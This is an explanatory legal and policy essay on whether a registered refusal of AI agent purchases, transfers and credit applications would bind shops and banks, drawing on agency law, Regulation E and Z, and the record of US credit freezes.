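Actual authority is permission the principal has really given. If Denise asks her friend Carol to buy a washing machine for up to $500 and Carol signs for one at $450, Denise has to pay. If Carol signs for one at $640, she has exceeded her actual authority.

Denise may still have to pay if Carol had apparent authority. This rule binds a principal to an agent's unauthorised act if the principal's own conduct led the other party to reasonably believe that the agent had permission. For example, Denise might have told the shop's manager that Carol buys things for her. Carol's own claim to have permission is not enough. If the shop never heard about the $500 limit, the limit doesn't help Denise.

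Muse doesn't fit this rule neatly. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of US agency law that courts often follow, treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it, not as an agent. On that view, a click by Muse counts as Denise's own. A court could instead treat Meta as Denise's agent and Muse as Meta's tool. Consumer Reports takes this view of companies that run an agent under its own identity, and thinks they may owe the user a duty of reasonable care.

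For a purchase, the two views often lead to the same result, because what the shop knew matters under both. If Meta is the agent, the shop must show that Meta seemed to have permission. If Muse is a tool, the shop must show that it was reasonable to treat the order as Denise's.

Courts tend not to let firms blame their own software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 decision in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Denise could answer that Air Canada chose and controlled its chatbot, whereas she cannot inspect or repair Muse. But the shop that shipped the washing machine had even less to do with choosing Muse than she did.

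### Contracts made by software

Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the model law, allows electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" what they did. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the trade group for US retail banks, suggests that this wording may help firms enforce contracts that no consumer saw. Section 14 also covers software dealing with a person, so Denise can't escape her two-year electricity contract merely because she never read it.

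But Section 14 doesn't determine whose contract it is. Under Section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person only if it was that person's act, which the other side may prove in any way, including by showing that a security check worked. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar condition, protecting contracts made through electronic agents as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. So a supplier still has to show that the budgeting app's click is attributable to Denise.

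Section 5 of the Act comes closest to allowing an advance refusal. The Act applies only if both sides have agreed to deal electronically, and someone who has agreed to one electronic transaction may refuse others. Nobody can give up that right by agreement. However, it lets people refuse electronic transactions, not AI agents specifically, and Denise wants to keep shopping online. Using it might not cancel a contract either, since the main effect would be to remove the Act's assurance that an electronic contract is as valid as a paper one.

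Consumer Reports finds another possibility in the Act's rules on errors. If a customer and a retailer agreed on a spending limit for the customer's agent, and the retailer failed to apply it, the customer might be able to reverse a purchase that exceeded the limit. A limit of $0 would amount to a refusal. But this right depends on an agreement with that retailer, so blocking agent purchases in a shop's own settings could have more legal force today than an entry in a national registry that the shop never agreed to check.

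### When a public list counts as notice

A shop can't rely on an agent's apparent authority if it has notice that the agent lacks permission. Under the Restatement, people have notice of a fact if they know it, have reason to know it, have received an effective notification of it, or should know it to fulfil a duty they owe someone else.

A shop that looks Denise up in the registry and sees her refusal knows about it. If the shop never looks, she would have to argue that it had reason to know, which is a weak argument while shops don't usually search a public list before a sale. If a statute required the shop to search the list to protect people like Denise, the shop should have known about her refusal even if it skipped the search. This is the main legal reason for wanting legislation as well as a registry.

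Partnership law shows that the legal effect of a public filing depends on the exact words of the statute. Under the Revised Uniform Partnership Act, which most states have adopted in some form, a partnership may file a public statement limiting what one partner can do. If it also records the statement with the local land records, buyers of the partnership's land are deemed to know about the limit. In ordinary business deals, outsiders are not deemed to know about a limit just because it is in a filed statement. But when a partner leaves, a filed statement gives everyone notice after 90 days. A refusal registry would need a statutory rule on who is deemed to know about a refusal, or each court would have to guess how much a refusal counted.

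Knowing about the refusal may still not be enough. If Denise has blocked only AI agents, the shop must also know, or have good reason to suspect, that an agent is buying. If Muse uses her login and saved card, even a shop that has checked the registry could reasonably believe that she is buying the machine herself. Blocking an act no matter who does it avoids this problem. If she has blocked all new electricity contracts, the supplier can't reasonably rely on any application in her name until she lifts the block.

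Denise could also lose her protection by what she does afterwards. If the washing machine arrives and she installs it, knowing she didn't order it, she will probably have to pay for it. Lawyers call this ratification, which means that a person who knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised deal adopts the deal. To keep her protection, she would need to object promptly and offer to send the machine back.

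Shops could fairly object to a very strong rule, because someone could register a refusal, let an agent shop anyway, and then disown only the bad purchases. A statute could deal with this by protecting a shop that checked the list and had no reasonable way to recognise the agent. Denise would then bear the loss when Muse poses as her, unless the statute placed it on Meta.

### The UNCITRAL model law

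UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It deals more directly with software that does something unexpected, but it binds nobody until a country enacts it.

Like Section 14, it prevents a contract from being challenged merely because no human reviewed it. It also lets the parties agree on how to decide whom an automated system's action belongs to. If they haven't agreed, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An impostor who sets an agent to apply for credit cards is the one using it, so the applications are not Denise's. The budgeting app is a harder case because Denise uses the app, but the app company switched on the agent and set its purpose, so she could argue that the company is the real user.

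Under a separate article, the other party may not rely on an automated action if the person responsible for the system could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that this person did not expect it. A registered refusal would be good evidence of the second condition, at least against a firm that had seen it. It would be weaker evidence of the first, because someone who connects Muse to her card can reasonably expect it to buy something. Denise would have a better case if Muse had made a less predictable purchase, such as four washing machines.

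### A $900 bank transfer

In the US, a refusal can already have legal force over money leaving a bank account, provided it reaches the bank. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, limit consumers' losses from unauthorised debit card payments and bank transfers.

Regulation E (*§ 1005.2 Definitions*, Consumer Financial Protection Bureau) defines an "unauthorized electronic fund transfer" as one that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority and from which the consumer receives no benefit. Apparent authority doesn't count, so a bank can't defend itself by showing that everything looked normal.

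Under a large exclusion, a transfer is not unauthorised if it was made by someone to whom the consumer gave an "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of getting into the account. A bank password fits that description. Under the official commentary, a consumer who gives a relative or co-worker access is fully liable even if that person goes beyond what the consumer allowed. The exclusion ends once the consumer has told the bank that "transfers by that person are no longer authorized".

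Suppose Denise gives Muse her bank password so that it can pay bills. It misreads an email and sends $900 to a roofer whose quote she had rejected. The roofer does no work, so she gets no benefit. If a court treats Meta as the person who made the transfer, the result depends on what she told her bank:

| Before the transfer | What Denise could lose |
|---|---|
| She gave Muse the password and told the bank nothing | $900 |
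| She then told the bank that Meta and Muse no longer had permission | $0, because the limits count only transfers made before notice |
| She gave Muse the password, and her only refusal was in a registry | $0 if the entry counts as notice to the bank; $900 if it doesn't |
| A thief stole the password and had an agent make the transfer | $50 if she reports the theft within two business days of learning of it; up to $500 if she reports it later |

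The ordinary rule is generous when a password is stolen. Even if Denise was careless with hers, the bank can't use that to increase her share of the loss. She could lose more on later transfers, but only if she ignored the theft for over 60 days after it appeared on a statement. If she gives the same password to an agent, however, she can lose all of the money.

A registry entry might count as notice to the bank. The CFPB's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* supports a fairly broad reading of notice. Denise gives notice when she takes the steps reasonably necessary to get the information to the bank, even if no particular employee receives it. She can do this in writing, and another person may do it for her. She doesn't need to know her account number if she identifies the account well enough. A registry that sent each new refusal to the person's banks would satisfy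 most of these conditions. If banks had to check the registry themselves, the argument that they had notice would be weaker, because neither Denise nor the registry would have sent them anything.

A bank may also have constructive notice, which means the law treats it as notified once it knows of circumstances that would lead it to reasonably believe an unauthorised transfer has happened or may happen. If the bank sees Denise's refusal in the registry and detects an agent in her account, she could argue that it had constructive notice.

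The exclusion's wording causes more trouble. Notice must concern "that person", and a refusal of all AI agents doesn't name anyone. "No longer" suggests that the customer gave permission and then withdrew it, but Denise might register her refusal in March and give Muse her password in June. Her bank would argue that giving the password replaced the refusal. The generous rules on how to give notice are in the section on liability limits, so a court would have to decide whether they also apply to the definition.

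Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. If Muse is only a tool, Denise made the transfer herself, and no notice could make it unauthorised. The Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's assistant as a tool in August, when it held that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. That case concerned a law against hacking, so it doesn't decide what Regulation E means, but a bank could use the same reasoning. An argument that helped people use agents at Amazon could then make it harder for them to get money back from their bank. The argument would fit a Dot less well, since a Dot runs on OpenAI's computers.

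In *New Reg E Liability*, the bank lawyer Lande (2026) gives the example of an agent that buys 260 chicken nuggets with its user's debit card. Lande notes that the user would have to show they received no benefit, which is difficult if the nuggets arrive. Denise would have the same problem with her washing machine. Regulation E helps users more when an agent sends money to the wrong place than when it buys real goods they didn't want.

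Lande also asks whether the user could claim to have been tricked into sharing the card number, having understood that the agent would never buy 260 of anything. Transfers count as unauthorised if the person making them obtained the access device through fraud. This would clearly cover a fake agent built to steal passwords, but an honest company whose agent makes a ridiculous mistake has probably not committed fraud.

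The Consumer Bankers Association explains that a bank must prove a transfer was authorised to hold a customer liable for it. A registered refusal should make that harder to prove, even if it didn't count as notice to the bank.

### Credit cards and European payments

Regulation Z, the US rule for credit cards, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority", so with a credit card it matters whether that person appeared to the shop to have the cardholder's permission. The Consumer Bankers Association thinks it is unclear at best whether letting an AI agent make purchases gives it such authority.

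Refusing in advance may not protect someone if sellers don't know about the refusal. In *Walker Bank & Trust v. Jones* (1983), a woman had asked her bank for credit cards in her husband's name. After they separated, she told the bank she would no longer pay for his purchases, but he kept using the cards. The Utah Supreme Court held her liable, partly because shops saw a valid card with his name on it and had no reason to doubt him.

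The official commentary to Regulation Z now has an exception much like the one in Regulation E. A cardholder who lets someone use a card is liable if that person spends too much, unless the cardholder has told the card issuer that the person no longer has permission. On this reading, a refusal sent to the issuer could work even if the shop never heard of it. As with bank transfers, it is uncertain whether the refusal could cover every AI agent, including ones Denise has never used.

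Denise is still better off in practice with a credit card, because she can dispute a charge before she pays the bill, whereas a debit card payment has already left her account. The card networks also offer more protection than the law requires, including no liability for unauthorised transactions, but the question of what counts as unauthorised remains. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that an agent looking for lower fees might pay through a newer system, such as one based on cryptocurrency, which may lack these protections.

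Under the EU's Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way they had agreed with their bank. The bank must show that it authenticated the payment properly, and a record that someone used the password is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer consented. The bank generally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A registered refusal would therefore be quite valuable if the bank accepted it as part of its agreement with the customer, for example by requiring a separate fingerprint check for any payment by an agent.

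European customers must also keep their login details safe, and those who fail to do so through gross negligence can bear the whole loss. A bank might argue that giving Muse a password was grossly negligent. As in the US, an entry in a public register would not automatically count as notice to the bank.

### Accounts opened by an impostor

The law is clearest when a stranger uses Denise's Social Security number to open an account. The contract doesn't bind her, because the stranger has no actual authority and she did nothing to make them look authorised. This is true whether the thief or an AI agent filled in the application, and even if she never registered a refusal.

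Proving that she didn't agree to the loan can still take Denise months. If the lender sues, it has to show that she agreed. But most disputes never reach court, and she has to get the records corrected herself. If the lender sues and the court papers go to an old address, it may win without proving much because she doesn't respond.

Under federal law, a credit bureau generally has four business days to block a false debt from her file once she has sent proof of her identity, an identity theft report and a statement identifying the debt. She can also ask the lender for a copy of the application. A refusal dated before the application would support her account, but she might still have to show that she hadn't lifted the refusal.

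A refusal could do more if it gave lenders a duty of care to Denise. Courts disagree about whether they already have one. In *Huggins v. Citibank* (2003), the Supreme Court of South Carolina held that banks owed no duty of care to a man whose identity a thief had used to get credit cards, since he was not their customer. In *Wolfe v. MBNA America Bank* (2007), a federal court in Tennessee let a similar victim's negligence claim go ahead. A lender that had seen a refusal and opened the account anyway would look careless, but in South Carolina the victim might still lose for lack of a duty.

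Congress has already attached such a duty to another kind of flag, the fraud alert. When a credit file carries one, a lender may not open new credit unless it has taken reasonable steps to confirm who is applying. The alert requires this check before any debt exists, which is mostly what a victim of identity theft needs from a refusal, but it doesn't change who owes the debt.

### The banks' new terms and the regulators

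In November, several large banks rewrote their terms to make customers liable for losses caused by agents. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that new terms at Wells Fargo took effect on 24 November. If a customer gives an agent their login or permission to make transactions, the bank treats the agent's transactions as approved by the customer, even if the agent misunderstood its instructions or went beyond them. Wells Fargo also says it has no duty to check whether the agent stayed within its limits. There is an exception where a consumer protection statute applies.

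Citi's terms go further, making customers responsible even if hackers break into the agent or steal the login from it, according to *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch. Citi's own agents don't expose customers to this extra liability. PNC also changed its terms, and Citizens emailed its customers a similar warning. PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, wants AI developers to bear responsibility for accidents as well.

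These terms can't override Regulation E. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, an article in the Federal Reserve's publication for banks, Consumer Compliance Outlook, explains that no agreement may make customers liable for more than the regulation allows. Customers also can't waive their rights under the Act. If hackers stole a customer's login from an agent company, the customer could argue that they never gave it to the hackers, so the usual limits apply regardless of Citi's terms. Citi might reply that the hackers acted through an agent to which the customer had given access.

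The terms therefore matter most where Regulation E is unclear, and it is unclear about registered refusals. If the refusal counts as notice, Wells Fargo's terms can't take away its effect. If it doesn't, a customer who refused all agents and later shared a password with one has agreed to terms that treat the agent's transfers as approved. American Banker's *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance* had already warned that the current rules might leave customers unprotected and damage banks' reputations.

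Regulators moved slowly for most of 2026. In January, the Consumer Bankers Association wrote that federal regulators had issued no specific guidance on consumer payments by agents and that new rules looked unlikely in the short term. In April, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announced that it, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation planned a formal request for information about AI. According to the Daily Record (2026), the request covers banks' own use of AI, including agents, and imposes no new rules. The responses may be useful to regulators, but the request does not determine who pays for Denise's $900.

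In early December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether lenders were unfairly trying to hold customers liable through the new terms. Regulators could act without a new rule because federal law already forbids banks from treating consumers unfairly or deceiving them. A bank could be doing both if it told customers they had to bear a loss when Regulation E protected them. No regulator appears to have announced a decision yet.

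### What would settle the question

A court could decide whether a registry entry counts as notice under Regulation E. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect agents to lead to litigation. But a registry would first have to exist, and a customer would have to lose enough money to justify a lawsuit. Few people will sue over $900, and many consumer contracts send disputes to private arbitration, where the result sets no precedent. Even a clear ruling might apply in only one part of the country.

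The CFPB could act faster by adding a few sentences to its official commentary. It could state that a registered refusal counts as notice to every bank required to check the registry, that the refusal covers AI agents the customer hasn't named, and that sharing a password doesn't cancel the refusal. It could make the same change for credit cards. This would solve most of the problem for payments, though a later director could reverse it. The bureau has no similar power over ordinary contracts, such as a two-year electricity deal.

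Card networks could do something similar through their own rules, which already bind the banks and shops that use them. The Consumer Bankers Association favours private rules of this kind for agent payments generally. The networks could require card issuers to honour a refusal even before Congress acts, but the requirement would cover only card payments.

A single statute could cover contracts, payments and new accounts. It would have to name the firms that must check for refusals, say when they are treated as knowing about a refusal, and provide that a refusal lasts until the person lifts it. It would also have to decide who bears the loss when a firm checks properly but can't tell that the customer is an agent. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act wouldn't do this, because it would register agent companies rather than people's refusals.

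A state could pass the statute instead of Congress, since contract law is mostly state law and Regulation E lets states cap consumers' liability below the federal limits. Ohio could make Denise's refusal count as notice to any supplier or bank she deals with there, although national banks might argue that federal law overrides some of the statute.

For now, she would do better to write to her bank. The letter should name Meta and Muse, state that neither may make transfers from her account, and ask that the notice stay in force until she withdraws it in writing. Regulation E treats written notice as given when she mails it. She should also change her password and not give Muse the new one. If Muse logged in the next day with a password she had just given it, the bank would have a good argument that she had changed her mind.

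## Would people use it? The record of US credit freezes

Even a refusal with full legal force protects only the people who register one. The US credit freeze is a good guide to how many people would do so, because it lets people refuse new credit in advance. Californians have been able to use it since 2003, and it has been free nationwide since 2018. In November 2021, the date of the most recent count from credit records, about one person in ten had a freeze.

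### How a freeze works

The three large US credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, each keep their own file on a person's loans, cards and repayments. None of them has to tell the others about a freeze, so to block new credit properly, Denise has to ask all three and prove her identity to each. Each bureau gives her a PIN or an online account that she can use to lift the freeze.

Suppose a thief then applies for a credit card in her name. The lender asks a bureau for her file, and the bureau refuses to release it. The bureau may tell the lender about the freeze, and the lender may treat the application as incomplete (Kunkel 2010, *Strengthening Credit Freeze Legislation in the States*). Most lenders will stop there, since they don't want to lend to someone whose debts they can't see. Because the freeze blocks the act itself, it also stops a thief's AI agent.

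But the freeze binds only the bureau, so a lender willing to do without the file can still open the account. The registry Denise needs would go further, because the lender itself would have a duty to refuse.

Denise can lift the freeze for a set period or for one named lender. An online request takes effect within a minute, and a phone request must take effect within an hour, according to a 2026 article from the radio station WFMD.

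Some parties can still see a frozen credit file. Under the typical state laws that Kunkel describes, Denise's existing lenders can see it to collect a debt, review her account or raise her credit limit. A credit monitoring service she has joined can see it too, as can government bodies for purposes such as collecting tax or child support. An agent with her login could therefore ask her card company for a higher limit, and the freeze wouldn't block the request.

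A fraud alert is milder than a freeze because it leaves the credit file open and relies on lenders to verify who is applying. Denise would need to contact only one bureau to place an alert, and that bureau must inform the other two.

### From California to a free freeze everywhere

California passed the first freeze law in 2001, and it took effect in January 2003. Other states followed, but some let people freeze their files only after someone had stolen their identity, which defeated much of the purpose. In a 2003 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) survey, 24% of victims who had accounts opened in their names took more than six months to find out.

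In November 2007 the three credit bureaus began offering freezes to everyone, including people in states without a freeze law. By 2010 all but two states had such a law, and only four still limited freezes to victims of identity theft.

At first, people typically had to send each bureau a certified letter with copies of their identity documents, and pay $10 or more every time they placed or lifted a freeze. Kunkel thought it absurd that lenders could grant credit instantly while people had to protect themselves by post. Some states then cut the fees or made bureaus lift a freeze within 15 minutes.

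Congress made credit freezes free after a breach at Equifax exposed the personal details of 147 million people. Hackers had access to the company's data from mid-May to July 2017, and Equifax told the public on 7 September. Senator Elizabeth Warren and others proposed a bill for free freezes, but Congress eventually included them in a much larger law that also loosened banking rules. The computer-crime news site Krebs on Security (2018) reported that Consumers Union, an advocacy group that had long wanted free freezes, opposed the larger bill partly because it could stop states from adding stronger protections. The change took effect in September 2018.

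### How many people have used it

The most reliable figures on take-up, the share of eligible people who have a protection in place, come from credit files. *Consumer Use of Fraud Alerts and Credit Freezes* (Cheney, Hunt and colleagues, 2014), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, is based on a random 5% sample of Equifax's files. *Prior Fraud Exposure and Precautionary Credit Market Behavior* (Blascak and Toh, 2022) uses the same source to study the response to the Equifax breach. *Just 17% Have Frozen Their Credit Reports and/or Set Up Fraud Alerts*, by the loan comparison company LendingTree, is based on more than 940,000 credit reports.

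Other figures come from surveys. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, surveyed 8,412 adults by phone in seven states where anyone could place a freeze (*Credit Report Freezes*, 2008). Krebs on Security reported a survey that the small business lender Fundera had commissioned after the Equifax breach. The Identity Theft Resource Center (2021), a charity that helps victims, surveyed 1,050 adults.

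| Source | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AARP | Spring 2007 | Adults who appeared to have a freeze | Under 1% |
| Kunkel, citing an FTC review | March 2008 | People using freezes under state laws | 125,000, or 0.07% |
| Cheney and colleagues | December 2012 | Equifax files with a freeze | About 668,000, or 0.3% |
| Blascak and Toh | 2016 to 2018 | Equifax files with a freeze | 0.7% on average before the breach, 2.8% after |
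| Krebs on Security | Early 2018 | Adults who said they froze a file after the breach | Almost 20% |
| LendingTree | November 2021 | Credit reports with a freeze | 10% |
| Identity Theft Resource Center | 2021 | Adults who said they had ever frozen their credit | Fewer than a third |

Cheney and colleagues also estimate that about 2 million people placed a fraud alert or a freeze in 2012. Nearly all of these were alerts. Their sample contains 8,442 new freezes that year, which implies about 169,000 nationwide.

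Estimates of how many people froze their credit differ most for the period after the Equifax breach. Almost 20% of adults said they had frozen a file, but 2.8% of Equifax's files had a freeze in the average quarter afterwards. Some people may have frozen their files only at Experian or TransUnion, but this seems unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap.

Many respondents probably confused a freeze with something else, perhaps a credit monitoring service, a card they had frozen in a banking app, or the similar "credit lock" that the bureaus sell. The ages also look odd, because 32% of millennials in the survey said they had frozen a file, compared with 12% of baby boomers, while the median age of people with a freeze in the Equifax files from 2008 to 2013 was 56.

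The Identity Theft Resource Center's figure is high partly because it includes anyone who had ever placed a freeze, even if they had since removed it. LendingTree's 10% is the better estimate of how many people had a freeze in place, and take-up could plausibly have risen that far after three years of free freezes. But LendingTree used its own consumer data, and people who compare loans online may not be typical.

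There seems to be no count of freezes from credit files for 2025 or 2026. The newest study, *Does Experience Matter?* (Blascak and Toh, 2026), examines the response to the 2017 breach.

### Why most people didn't freeze

In 2007 only 28% of AARP's respondents knew that credit bureaus had to offer a freeze, and just 2% of those knew what it was called. By 2021 more than three-quarters of the people the Identity Theft Resource Center surveyed said they were familiar with the process. Most of those who had not frozen their credit thought they didn't need to. Another 11% of respondents had never done so because they wrongly believed that a freeze would affect their credit score or cost money.

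Blascak and Toh describe the decision with a simple model. A person places a freeze if

τx > c

where x is the loss they feel they face from fraud, τ is the share of it they think a freeze would prevent, and c is the cost in money, time and effort. The perceived loss x depends on how likely and how large they think the loss is, and on how much the idea frightens them. If they have never heard of freezes, c is effectively infinite.

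Older figures collected by Cheney and colleagues show how close the decision to freeze could be. About 1.2% of adults were victims of new-account fraud in 2012, and in the FTC's 2003 survey such victims lost $1,180 and 60 hours on average. Multiplying these gives an expected loss of $14 and 43 minutes a year. Freezing credit at all three bureaus often cost $30 and took a morning's paperwork, and lifting the freeze meant more fees. A freeze was probably worthwhile for someone who kept it for several years, but people who thought their risk was below average could reasonably decide against it.

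Fees discourage people from freezing their credit. Among AARP's respondents aged 50 and over, 11% said they would be very or extremely likely to place a freeze if lifting it cost $10 per bureau, compared with 51% if lifting it was free. After the Equifax breach, people who said they had frozen their credit reported paying $23 on average.

But removing the fees raised take-up to only about 10%, far below 51%. Even that increase may be partly due to publicity about the breach. People are also much more willing to tell a pollster they would do a chore than to do it.

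Uptake was also low after an earlier breach. In October 2012 South Carolina's tax department announced that hackers had exposed the Social Security numbers of 3.8 million taxpayers. Fraud alerts were free, yet only about 83,000 residents, or 2.2% of those with credit files, placed an alert or a freeze in the following months. The state also offered free credit monitoring, so some of the others may have felt protected already.

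The best evidence on effort comes from the identity protection company LifeLock, which used to file hundreds of thousands of fraud alerts for its customers. These alerts expired after 90 days. In September 2009, LifeLock settled a lawsuit by Experian and agreed to stop filing them. The number of basic alerts on file then fell from about 2.1 million that month to 0.8 million in December. Some customers started renewing their own alerts, but evidently most did not.

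People who place a freeze, by contrast, usually keep it. Between 2010 and 2013, about 98% of those who had only a freeze still had one three months later. A freeze lasts until its owner lifts it, so keeping it takes no effort, and a refusal of AI agents should work the same way.

### Who froze after the Equifax breach

In the quarters after the breach was announced, past fraud victims were 0.1 to 0.25 percentage points more likely to place a new freeze than people with no such history. Because freezes were so rare, this was a relative increase of about 25%. Blascak and Toh identified past victims by looking for an extended fraud alert, which requires an official report of identity theft.

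Blascak and Toh also looked at people who had probably been through an earlier breach at the health insurer Anthem, in 2015, without becoming victims of fraud. They were about 30% more likely to place a freeze. Studies of other dangers tend to find that a near miss makes people less careful. Blascak and Toh think the Anthem breach had the opposite effect because it taught people what a freeze was and how to get one.

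That explanation fits the evidence on awareness, but the test is indirect. Blascak and Toh had no list of Anthem's customers, so they counted people as exposed if they lived in one of the nine states where the breach had affected more than a quarter of the population. Many of those people had no connection with Anthem.

People who froze their credit also tended to have their finances in good order. In the data from 2008 to 2013, people with a freeze had an average credit score of 765, compared with 693 for everyone. People with low scores were more likely to get an extended fraud alert, usually after a thief had already used their details.

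Use of these protections doesn't closely follow risk either. LendingTree reports that Rhode Island and Kansas had by far the most identity theft complaints per resident in the first nine months of 2021, but ranked 17th and 18th for freezes and alerts combined. In Colorado, 27% of credit reports had a freeze or an alert, compared with 6% in Tennessee.

A registry for AI agents that relied on people to sign up would probably miss many of those who most needed it. For example, Denise, who does billing for a living, might well register, but her father, who has never heard of Muse, probably would not.

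### Did freezes reduce fraud?

A freeze stops an ordinary application for credit, but no published study appears to isolate how much fraud freezes have prevented. Blascak and Toh's 2026 paper comes closest, comparing people who froze their files after the Equifax breach with people who didn't. Those with a freeze later had fewer credit applications on file and fewer accounts, but their credit scores were no different.

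This is reassuring about the burden a freeze puts on its users, but it is weak evidence about fraud. The missing applications could have come from thieves, or they could have been for loans that the person decided not to seek. People who expect to borrow less are also more likely to place a freeze.

Researchers could instead compare states before and after their freeze laws, as they have done for laws that make companies tell customers about data breaches. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft* (Romanosky, 2021) used seven years of data from the FTC and other sources to study the effect of those laws. Kesari (2024) found fewer reports of identity theft in states that had closed loopholes for breaches of encrypted data. Neither study can substitute for a test of freezes.

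Such a test would be difficult because so few people froze their credit under the early laws. If 0.3% of a state's residents had a freeze and every freeze worked perfectly, new-account fraud would fall by about 0.3%. Nobody would notice a change that small, given that identity theft complaints to the FTC rose by 47% in the two years to the end of 2012. The 2018 law led more people to freeze their credit, but it applied in every state at once. Researchers might still be able to measure its effect by comparing the four states where freezes were already free with the rest.

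The number of victims of new-account fraud rose by 31% between 2024 and 2025, according to WFMD's report on a 2026 study by the research firm Javelin. This doesn't prove that freezes fail. If nine people in ten have no freeze, the whole increase could have happened among them. A thief who meets a freeze can also move on to another name on the same stolen list, so a freeze can protect its owner without reducing the total number of victims.

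The increase does show that a free and fairly well-known protection can be available for seven years while the fraud it targets keeps growing. Supporters of a voluntary registry for AI agents should expect it to do little beyond protecting the people who join.

### How thieves get round a freeze

There seems to be no public count of how often thieves get past freezes. The known weaknesses can still help anyone designing a registry, because each one shows where a safeguard is missing.

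The most obvious weakness is the identity check when someone asks to lift a freeze. A PIN helps because it isn't in the records that thieves usually steal. But people lose their PINs, and the bureau then has to verify who is asking for a new one. If it relies on a name, a birth date and a Social Security number, a thief can pass the check once those details leak, as they did from Equifax itself. *Why the Equifax Breach Should Not Have Mattered* (2018) proposes digital credentials that firms could verify, so that knowing someone's personal details would no longer be enough to impersonate them.

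Some credit files are also held outside the three large bureaus. American Default's *Credit freeze*, an online glossary, names Innovis, a smaller bureau, and NCTUE, which holds records on phone and utility customers. People have to freeze these separately, and few will have heard of them. Even among the large bureaus, a lender may check only one, so one unfrozen file can be enough for a thief to get credit. No single request freezes every file a firm might consult.

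A credit freeze does not stop fraud that involves no credit check, such as taking over an existing bank account, claiming a tax refund or getting a job in someone else's name. The student loans sought in Jennah Haque's name fall into the same gap. A duty to check for refusals would close it.

A freeze also does little against invented identities, in which a criminal combines a real Social Security number with a false name and birth date. The bureau may treat this combination as a new person and create a new file, which the number's real owner hasn't frozen. TransUnion put US lenders' exposure to this kind of fraud at more than $3.3 billion at the end of 2024. The missing safeguard is a reliable check that the name, birth date and number belong together before anyone opens a file or an account. A registry that searched only for Denise's name would have the same weakness, so it should also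 search for her number.

People also leave a gap themselves when they lift a freeze and forget to restore it, unless the lift ends automatically.

### What carries over to AI agents

The first lesson is that people should have to register only once. Placing all three freezes may now take less than half an hour, according to *Only 3% of consumers freeze credit after data breach*, a post on a site that tracks breaches. But even half an hour is a long time for someone who doesn't think they are at risk. The Identity Theft Resource Center wants a common system that would let people freeze or unfreeze all their files at once. Fraud alerts already work much like this, so the bureaus can evidently share a request.

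LifeLock's history suggests that take-up would be much higher if a company could register refusals for its customers. A bank, a phone company or an AI agent could do this. But the registry would have to check that the person had agreed, since rival firms and controlling partners could misuse it.

Timing is harder to get right, because people tend to think about freezes after a breach, and even then few place one. Only 3% of the Identity Theft Resource Center's respondents had frozen their credit after receiving a breach notice. Hackers first reached Equifax's data almost four months before the public heard about the breach. A thief whose agent can apply to thirty lenders in one night needs far less time than that. It would be better to offer the refusal before anything goes wrong, for example when someone opens a bank account or connects Muse to their email.

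Lifting a freeze also has to be quick. In AARP's survey, 79% of people said it was important to be able to lift one within 15 minutes, which credit bureaus can now do.

AI agents also make it riskier to lift a freeze for all lenders at once. If Denise lifts hers for a week while she looks for a car loan, a thief's agent can apply everywhere during that week. Lifting it for one named lender would limit the thief to that lender, so a registry should make this the easiest option.

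### Should everyone start with a freeze?

Low take-up has led some people to argue that credit files should be frozen unless their owners choose otherwise. The privacy lawyer Chris Jay Hoofnagle proposed this in *Putting Identity Theft on Ice* (2005), when only a few states had freeze laws. More recently, the advocacy group Fair Share argued in *We can stop identity theft* that stolen data would be of little use to a thief if every file were frozen.

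The strongest reason to freeze credit by default is that the firms best placed to stop fraud have little incentive to do so. Kunkel points out that a shop with strict identity checks may lose customers to one that grants credit instantly. Credit bureaus bear little of the cost of identity theft and can even profit from it by selling credit monitoring. A default freeze would make lenders wait for the customer's permission and would protect people who had never heard of credit freezes.

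Kunkel nevertheless preferred to keep freezes voluntary. Otherwise, in 2010, the bureaus would have had to enrol the 99% of people who didn't use freezes, and many would have learned of the change only when a lender turned them down. Kunkel compares this to the US switch to digital television, which Congress had to delay despite a long publicity campaign.

This objection is weaker than it was in 2010, now that people can lift a freeze online in a minute. But someone who has never dealt with a credit bureau would still have to prove their identity, possibly three times, on the day they needed a loan. That would be hardest for people without a smartphone, a fixed address or up-to-date documents. Blascak and Toh found that freezes don't lower credit scores, but they studied people who had chosen to freeze, so their finding is limited evidence about people who hadn't.

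A default freeze might also make lifting a freeze less secure. Far more people would be locked out and in a hurry, so the bureaus would be under pressure to make the identity check easier to pass, which would also help thieves.

Kunkel proposes instead to give everyone a PIN-protected account with the bureaus. People who chose strong security would lose at most $50 to new-account fraud, while those with weak security could lose up to $5,000. This would give people a reason to act, but it seems unfair. Victims generally owe nothing today when a stranger borrows in their name, and those with weak security would often be the people who found the system hardest to use.

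For AI agents, the case for a default depends on what it would block. Denise could lift a default freeze on new credit and still have Muse fill in the form. Blocking all purchases by agents by default would be much harder to justify, because millions of people already use agents and would have to lift the block constantly.

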